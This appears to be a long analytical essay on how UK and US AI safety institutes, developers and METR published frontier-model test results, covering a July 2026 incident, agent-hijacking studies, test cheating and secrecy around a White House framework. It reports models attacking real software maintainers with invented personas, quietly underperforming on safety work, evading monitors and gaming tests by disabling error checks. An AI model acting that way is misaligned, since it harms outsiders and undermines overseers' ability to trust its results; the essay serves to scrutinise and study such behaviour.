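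This is a fairly full disclosure. OpenAI even wrote that Astra had performed "malicious actions", while the institute used the milder "unsanctioned" in its title. But the card does not compare Astra with earlier models on this test, although OpenAI compared it with Sol on nearly all of its own alignment tests. The table puts some of those tests beside the comparison that UK AISI researchers published in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

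| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access block | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target planted in a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
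| Tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders during a simulated hacking task | UK AISI | 7% | 32% |

The two hacking tests are the closest match. In both, the testers switched off the cyber safeguards, gave the model a very hard challenge and recorded whether it attacked anything out of bounds. But the models ranked in opposite orders on the two tests.

The results most likely differ because the tests used different kinds of target. OpenAI planted its forbidden target inside the testing system, where the model could reach it with a moderately difficult hack. In UK AISI's test, the model had to go onto the simulated internet and work on other people's software, often over many steps. A model could learn to leave the first kind of target alone without learning to leave the second alone. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that a zero on its test "provides limited evidence about other tasks",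 but the overview doesn't include this warning.

The two statements are about different measurements, so both can be true. OpenAI's sentence about restrictions is a fair summary of its own tests. Its claim about authorised scope is too broad, because an outside tester found the opposite in a setting designed to test scope. OpenAI may not have had the institute's figures for Sol when it released the model, but the card's change log runs to 29 September, the day after the institute's post, and lists no added comparison.

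The overview also relied heavily on this reassurance. If monitors can miss bad behaviour, the company depends more on the model not attempting it, and UK AISI's result is directly relevant to whether the model would.

The reported attack rates also differ, without explanation. The card gives 12%, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) cites 29.2% from the institute's September report, and the October figure is 32%. With 499 runs, chance can't account for the gap between 12% and 29%. The figures probably come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting an attack. A reader who saw only the card would have thought the attacks less than half as common as the institute reported in September.

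The institute's comparison also has a weakness. Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for GPT-5.5. Astra may therefore have attacked more often partly because it was treating the exercise as a game. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that this complicates the results, and they left Astra out of a related set of experiments for the same reason. They added that the attacks were out of scope even in a simulation. OpenAI had included this caveat in the card, along with the institute's reply that other companies' models had wrongly called real environments simulated before attacking them.

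UK AISI had seen no sabotage of safety research in its tests of Astra. In November, OpenAI published findings that the model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that its monitors mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). OpenAI used different tests, so the institute wasn't necessarily wrong, but its caution about what its tests might miss now looks well judged.

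### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI designed its test of Astra after real attacks of the same kind, some of which had happened during its own testing. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs of cyber tests with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

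This time the institute was also reporting its own failure. It had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and it admitted it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Errors in some of the task instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve in the intended way. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the security team noticed odd traffic on 28 July.

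Outsiders mostly criticised the set-up. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment reasonable practice and the disclosure the right decision, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running.

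The report is frank, but the institute shaped the message in places, much as a company might. It described the model's conduct as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and said it had found this in a controlled evaluation. The evaluation was not controlled in the ordinary sense, because the model contacted strangers for many hours before anyone noticed.

The institute also wrote that it had not anticipated anything so severe. But on 21 July, four days before the incident began, it had reported that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests, and had described one attempt that could have succeeded if the institute's systems had been less secure. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking strangers, but these attempts gave the institute a recent reason to watch its runs closely.

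The institute wrote in its post that some actions had "a limited real-world effect" in contained circumstances, and that a member of the public had opened the suspicious code in a secure, isolated environment. The technical report, which Willison quoted and described, adds that the model briefly had access to that environment.

UK AISI also reassured readers that the models, as tested, were not commercially available. This seems less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for Sol. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, only invited customers can use Mythos 5, but they get it without the classifiers that protect its public counterpart, Fable 5.

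Anthropic's first response was milder than the institute's report. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the company as saying the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. This response emphasized testing methods and did not address what was wrong with the model. In September, the company published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), about four other cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and promised to assess the UK transcripts as well.

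### Two analyses on the same day

The promised text, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out on 23 October. The institute released its own analysis the same day, as the technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues and a shorter post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). By then Anthropic's tone had changed completely.

| | UK AISI, August | UK AISI, October | Anthropic, October |
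|---|---|---|---|
| Runs discussed | 10 of 122, all models | The worst run, plus new simulations | 9 of 43, Mythos 5 only |
| Effect on outsiders | Investigations "have not evidenced" harm | "No real-world harm was caused" | Actions "impacted real people and organizations" |
| Description of the conduct | "Potentially deceptive" | "Motivated reasoning" | "A severe form of dishonesty" |

The counts agree, because the tenth run was GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they leave different impressions. The institute reported ten of 122 runs (8%) and added that the overwhelming majority had gone as intended. Anthropic reported nine of 43 (21%). Anthropic chose the denominator that makes its own model look worse, and it is the right one for judging Mythos 5.

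The institute became more confident in its statements about harm between August and October, while Anthropic used the broader word "impacted". The two accounts differ only in emphasis, since neither reported lasting damage. "Impacted" seems the better description for a maintainer who had to deal with malicious code and a set of invented people.

Anthropic also judged the conduct itself more harshly than the institute did. Its phrase about dishonesty, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), is a kind of moral judgement the institute avoided. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) summed up Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty.

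The institute's experiments may damage the model's reputation more than Anthropic's adjectives do. During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the moment just before the attack. Agents on long tasks work from a running summary of what they have done, and the researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

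After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

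The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments all supported the same kind of conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 would argue that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, which suggests that the cause was not a lack of ability. The researchers admitted that their evidence about the cause was indirect, because they didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model.

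They then ran 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. The rate was 8% for the older Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. On the face of it, this is very good news for Anthropic, because its newer models almost never did this.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the reason is better training or newer models' greater ability to notice when someone is testing their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently credit training. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, and the newer models did so far more often. Anthropic knows much more about how it trained its models, but it also has an obvious interest in the training explanation. The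 published rates cannot settle this disagreement, which is the most important difference between the October accounts.

Each account also includes details missing from the other. Anthropic discussed the other eight Mythos 5 runs, while the institute concentrated on the worst one and tested other companies' models for the same fault. The institute also repeated an admission from Anthropic's September assessment that one of the company's own monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

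The broad agreement between the October texts is weaker evidence than it looks. UK AISI's post described Anthropic's analysis as independent, but in the full report Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they had "worked closely with Anthropic" and that the two groups shared and discussed their findings. A few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted ones. The institute is giving the transcripts to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

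## What the American institute published on American models

In 2026, UK AISI wrote several posts about individual American models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, while its American counterpart wrote none. The American institute published its last study devoted to an American model in January 2025. Since then it has published many figures on OpenAI and Anthropic models, but mostly as comparisons in reports about Chinese models.

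NIST keeps a list of the institute's releases. These are the ones since the o1 report that contain findings on American models:

| Date | Subject | American models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | Agent hijacking | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| 28 November 2025 | Cheating on agent tests | GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, Opus 4 and others |
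| November 2025 or later | Kimi K2 Thinking | "Leading U.S. models" |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and two older Opus models |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Not named in the text |

The institute also published an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026. Its two newest releases are guidance on running tests and handling incidents.

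### The hijacking study

US AISI published its hijacking study three days before President Trump took office. The page on CAISI's *Technical Blog* now credits the work to CAISI, which did not exist at the time. NIST last updated the page in December 2025.

The study used AgentDojo, a free testing tool from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings where someone might use an agent: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each test, the user asks for something ordinary, and the agent comes across a document or message containing an attacker's instructions. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries them out. Institute staff spent several days fixing bugs in the tool and adding more serious attacks, such as getting the agent to run a program from an untrusted address or send all the user's cloud files to a stranger.

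The upgraded Sonnet resisted known attacks fairly well, and the strongest of them worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from both institutes then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back for the final test. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

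Repeated tries also raised the average success rate across five kinds of malicious task, from 57% on one try to 80% when the attacker had 25. If every scenario had the same 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed, so the attacks seem to have worked easily in most scenarios and hardly ever in about a fifth. Running a malicious script was among the tasks that often succeeded, while the most elaborate one, stealing files and demanding a ransom, rarely did.

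US AISI described the design, gave the success rates and released its improvements to the tool, but the post does not include the wording of the new attacks. The post names the product, which was already on the market. When CAISI hijacked ChatGPT Agent later that year, the public learned the success rate from OpenAI, which did not give the number of attempts.

### The post on cheating

The clearest exception to the pattern is a post on CAISI's research blog about a search of its old test records. CAISI used a language model to look for cases where an agent had reached the answer in a way the testers had not intended, and staff checked the successful ones by hand.

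On Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 once. When asked to fix real software bugs, o3 twice looked up someone else's fix. On five of 498 such tasks, o4-mini passed the automatic checks without properly fixing the bug, for example by disabling the line of code that reported the error. Opus 4 and several OpenAI models passed a test that required them to exploit a particular vulnerability without actually exploiting it. GPT-4o did so by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding.

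CAISI has been willing to publish unflattering facts about named American models, including some results in which they look worse than Chinese ones. For example, it found no successful online look-ups on Cybench by the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked, perhaps because they were less capable agents.

CAISI's post is about how to run better tests. In it, CAISI admitted its own mistakes, including accidentally leaving a Cybench answer in a file the agents could read. It cautioned that the counts cover what its search tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. CAISI did not discuss whether a model that cheats on a test might also misbehave in real use, which is largely what UK AISI's posts on similar behaviour are about.

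### American models as the yardstick

In late September 2025 NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts for CAISI's findings on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Five days later it announced a full CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek. The two publications followed different instructions. CAISI's task with American developers was to collaborate, while President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to CAISI, directs it to research Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them.

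The announcement about DeepSeek quotes Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The 8% is much lower than the 77.8% UK AISI recorded for Sonnet in 2024, but the tests were different and the announcement does not give separate figures for each company. A common jailbreak is also a fairly easy test. The month before, OpenAI had disclosed that UK AISI got past every layer of GPT-5's biological safeguards with an attack of its own.

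According to the announcement, agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than American ones to follow a hijacker's instructions. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't work out from this ratio how often their own agent would fail. The same ratio would result from failure rates of 60% for DeepSeek and 5% for the American models, or of 12% and 1%.

Later reports give scores for each model. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. On a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 eight days earlier with a system card that contained no scores from CAISI. Customers could now find the American government's figures in the report on DeepSeek.

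CAISI also combined the results from all its benchmarks into one scale, using a method developed for exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 4.5 times as good. On a task that Opus 4.6 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 82% of the time. This is a direct government ranking of an OpenAI model against an Anthropic one, though Opus 4.6 was two months older and Anthropic already had a stronger model in Mythos Preview.

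That model appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. An appendix gives these scores:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks on the engine that runs code in Chrome | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| Hacking challenges | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |
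| Rewriting software in another language | 80.1% | 78.0% | 60.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on the hacking challenges could easily be luck, because each score has a standard error of almost three points. Mythos Preview's lead in writing browser attacks is far too large to be luck. CAISI switched off the companies' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them.

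CAISI published the American models' scores with almost no interpretation. UK AISI had judged what GPT-5.5 might do to a real company network. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, but did not say what those models could do to a real target. In a comparison like this, a high hacking score for an American model counts as an American lead, although the same score would have looked like a warning in a report on Mythos Preview.

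CAISI tested safeguards on the models as released to the public. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. This is one of the few published government results on biology for named American models, though CAISI graded only whether and how fully the models answered, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI also tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and counted only the most effective one for each model. This allows a fair comparison between countries, but public jailbreaks are much weaker than the attacks both institutes had developed against OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025.

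The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out six days after the GLM-5.2 report and does not name the American models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most cyber-capable American models ran code of their choosing on the target in an average of 20 of 41 browser tasks. This is the most serious outcome such an attack can have, and Kimi K3 never achieved it. The institutes presented the result as evidence that Kimi K3 trails the American models. They also reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated company network in earlier testing. The best of them did so in seven of ten attempts, but the institutes did not identify it. Leaving out the names protected little, because CAISI had just published named scores on the same browser benchmark.

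### Acting on models without publishing tests

On 2 June 2026, between the DeepSeek report in May and the two July reports, President Trump signed an executive order that changed the government's approach to testing. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the order set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. It also required a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

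About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid worries that models such as Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave it. The Journal did not name its sources, and the White House spokeswoman described a "whole-of-government effort" in her reply but did not address the pause. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

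Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, objected to the pause. In a letter published as his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and companies, citing CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within four weeks of the letter, so either the pause had ended or it did not cover Chinese models. No report devoted to an American model has appeared since.

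Meanwhile, the government had begun to intervene in releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute at New York University, called the order a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

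NIST's list contains no assessment of either model from before or after the order. Readers therefore can't tell from the centre's publications whether tests had found a particular danger, or what had changed by 1 July. Because the order was about foreign users, the government may have been worried about who had the model rather than about a new test result. The detailed government account of what Mythos 5 could do is in UK AISI's August incident report.

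The other case involved GPT-5.6. Lawfare reports that OpenAI limited the model's first release at the US government's request. CAISI has published no assessment of this model either. The government test results that customers could read were UK AISI's findings on alignment and monitorability, which appeared in a system card written by OpenAI.

### The unpublished framework

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials also would not release the rules for testing to the public, although they went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. They told the companies that they planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

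Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models. Certain "trusted partners" would get early access to models, but in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would be among them. The answer matters for UK AISI, but Britain did not respond to the reporters' questions.

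A developer that had not seen the rules could hardly judge whether to volunteer. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read them were the big ones. By then, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the rules.

In September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The national cyber director's office then refused to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release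 Information on AI Testing Framework*. At the start of November, *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reported that the office had withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security among its grounds.

### The reasons for silence

Officials have relied most on national security to justify secrecy, and it is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack. Publishing exact thresholds might also show a developer how to stay just below them.

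Security is a much weaker reason for withholding everything. In January 2025, US AISI published success rates for its attacks on Claude without publishing the attacks. In July 2026, when worries about Mythos were at their height, CAISI published Mythos Preview's score for writing browser attacks. UK AISI wrote about the same model's hacking abilities in April, although Britain also has national security to protect. Withholding the framework is even harder to defend, because a definition of which models it covers would not help an attacker.

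Critics also worry about how secrecy affects the decisions themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump’s new AI executive order* argues that people can't easily contest a decision without seeing the basis for it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the approach contrary to the rule of law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favours light regulation, told Semafor that it amounted to "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing". The June order is a concrete example, since a company lost the use of its best models for almost three weeks and the government's testing centre published nothing about them.

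Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold test findings. A developer can reasonably expect a tester to keep private what it may see of an unreleased model or a classifier's design. But a score on a public benchmark is hardly a trade secret, especially when OpenAI and Anthropic publish such scores themselves.

The argument from voluntary cooperation is stronger. A company that expects an embarrassing report could stop handing over models, and then the government would learn nothing. UK AISI runs the same risk and publishes anyway. It has mostly kept its access, although Anthropic withheld a model from UK AISI's pre-release testing in September 2026. OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to be strengthened the week before news of the pause, so it was not trying to keep CAISI weak, though calling for a stronger CAISI is not the same as asking it to publish.

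## Who decided what was published and in what words

Someone can control the public account of a government test by refusing access to the model, deciding whether to publish any findings, editing or approving the text, or choosing the publication date. Different parties can hold these powers. For example, an institute could be free to publish whatever it liked but be refused access for its next test for doing so.

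The agreements between the institutes and the developers ought to show who holds which power, but very little of them is public.

### The agreements

Neither institute has published the text of a testing agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic. The only public source on the American memoranda of 2024 is NIST's announcement, which covers access, joint research and feedback but not confidentiality, prior review or publication.

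By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both memoranda of understanding (MOUs). A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mainly about new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, says the older partnerships now reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but does not explain which terms changed. The agreements support testing in classified environments. Results from such tests may be secret from the start, so CAISI could publish less even if no clause restricted it.

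The UK technology department, DSIT, has published three full memoranda with AI developers, but these are broad economic partnerships in which UK AISI plays a small part. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one sentence about UK AISI, which covers continuing joint research on the abilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) adds a possible "technical information sharing programme". In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind went further and agreed to give UK AISI priority access to its models.

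None of the three has a clause on confidentiality, on a developer's right to review what the institute writes, or on publishing test results. UK AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind that covers "joint publications". These would come from shared research on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning, not from the institute's tests of the company's products.

The three memoranda are voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice" to any binding agreements. That wording allows for a separate contract but doesn't show that one exists. The April 2024 memorandum between the two governments also mentions "contracts". The companies probably received a written promise of confidentiality before handing over unreleased models. But a promise to protect a company's secrets is much narrower than a right to approve a report, and nothing public shows that OpenAI or Anthropic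 has such a right over either institute.

Freedom-of-information law has not supplied the missing information. The best-known lawsuit, by Protect Democracy, is about the White House's 2026 testing framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the non-profit had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the scheme. The government withheld all 60 pages it found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Even if the lawsuit succeeded completely, it would not make the 2024 memoranda or their replacements public.

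### Access

The evidence on access is much better. At least in Britain, developers decide whether to give government testers access to their models. In October 2025 a technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models and did so "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute chooses which models to ask for, but it can't make a company agree. In its 2024 policy, the AI Safety Institute wrote that it lacked the capacity to test every model and would select them by estimated risk.

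The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to its new model, Mythos 5.1, before launching it on 1 September 2026, but did give access to comparable American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls it the first time for a major model. The narrower claim is safer, because Anthropic had reported no new government tests of dangerous capabilities for Opus 4.1. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, so the institute could not test it as a customer after the launch.

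Anthropic gave no public explanation. The timing fits a punishment for UK AISI's report on Mythos 5's attacks on real people, published four weeks earlier. Another possible reason is that the US government had cut off foreign users from Anthropic's best models in June, and British officials thought American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration. UK AISI's October analysis includes results for Mythos 5.1, so the institute apparently got access in the end.

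Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights quoted by TNW, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Britain was considering mandatory testing in August but had not announced it.

The American government has more leverage than the British government. ITPro reported that Anthropic offered it expanded early access to end the export controls of June 2026. Testing in the United States is officially voluntary, but a company that has just been subject to export controls may not feel free to refuse.

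### The decision to publish

British documents describe publication as the institute's decision, within limits that nobody has specified. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI access to their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February another MP asked what information the department held on the institute's assessment of Grok, xAI's model. Narayan's reply in March repeated the line about running commentary but did not mention publishing results (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026).

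Neither answer indicates who judges whether a finding is too commercially sensitive to publish. It could be the company, the institute or a minister.

The government doesn't apply the rule very strictly either. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, unprompted, that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week". OpenAI had already disclosed the testing in its system card, which may be why the spokesperson felt able to mention it.

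When UK AISI published its first results in May 2024, it gave the models colour pseudonyms such as red and purple, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Readers could not tell whose models had done badly. Six months later, the UK and US institutes named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the title of a report. No public document shows whether they needed Anthropic's consent.

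In the United States, most test results stay private. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of then unreleased models. Only a handful have led to a public report. Some of the tests were probably always meant for the government's own use.

The only reported order to stop publishing came in June 2026, when government officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, though its staff now also report informally to the White House. So political officials have at least some control over whether American findings are published. It is unknown whether OpenAI or Anthropic could also stop a report.

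### The text and the date

No public document gives a developer the right to edit or approve either institute's reports, and none rules out such a right. There is some indirect evidence about the British institute.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute described writing and approving draft reports before it receives the model. These drafts cover the background, the methods and the "headline statements to be expected". If staff still work this way, they settle the framework of a report before the developer has any results to object to, though they could still soften the wording later.

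The institute also wanted enough time to report its findings to the developer before release. A company can therefore dispute a result before the public hears of it, even without a formal right of review. But UK AISI also asked for guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and a company without its own record of a test has less material for disputing a draft. Anthropic says on its transparency page that outside testers use settings that prevent storage "when eligible".

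It is also unclear whether the institutes approved what the companies wrote about them. UK AISI published its September 2025 notice within a day of the companies' posts, so it probably knew the posts were coming. OpenAI would have taken a risk by attributing an opinion to UK AISI without checking with the institute first. But neither UK AISI nor NIST mentioned seeing a draft.

The wording of the American notice's last paragraph came from diplomats or their drafters, not from a company. That paragraph describes the two institutes as "working towards best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models", metrology being the science of measurement. The same phrase appears in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, a technology deal that the US and British governments signed in September 2025. The memorandum also gives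 the institutes a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation", which NIST repeated almost word for word a few days later.

The publication dates vary too much to follow a fixed rule. The joint reports came out 28 and 13 days after the models did. In September 2025 the companies published first, and CAISI's notice followed 13 days later. UK AISI published its post on GPT-6 Astra's attacks 25 days after the model's release. In October 2026 UK AISI and Anthropic published on the same day, which they must have arranged. A developer chooses its launch date, but there is no evidence that either company can set the date of an institute's own report.

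### A private evaluator's terms

METR, the non-profit reviewing the transcripts of the July incident, has been much more open about its terms. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and stated at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". METR (2026) explained in a footnote that the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about risk. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

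METR had put the same note on its report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote in a comment on LessWrong that METR had redacted three things from its August 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent the company. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions.

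OpenAI's review left some unflattering findings in the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. This made the main result, a time horizon at a 50% success rate, almost meaningless. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust.

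METR also called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had detected and shared the model's misbehaviour. METR gave reasons for this view and may well be right, but readers will take it differently once they know that OpenAI had to approve the post.

A company's review does not necessarily delay a report. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the GPT-5 evaluation 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. The page also labels each evaluation as a partnership or as having no company involvement, and the three with no involvement are all of Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI's fullest reports are also about Chinese models. Politics is one reason for that, but evaluators can also write more freely about a model when they don't need anyone to grant them access.

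The institutes may not have accepted METR's terms, because a government has more bargaining power. METR takes no payment for this work but depends on companies for access and free use of their models, while a government can pass laws or restrict exports. A public body also owes the public more. The UK government founded its institute on the belief that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations", and METR, as a non-profit, has made no such promise on behalf of taxpayers.

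Government staff also have duties that METR's staff do not. They may hold secret information about weapons or foreign hackers, and American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. CAISI might therefore show a company its draft as a precaution, even if their agreement had no review clause. Such a check for secrets wouldn't by itself give the company a say over the conclusions.

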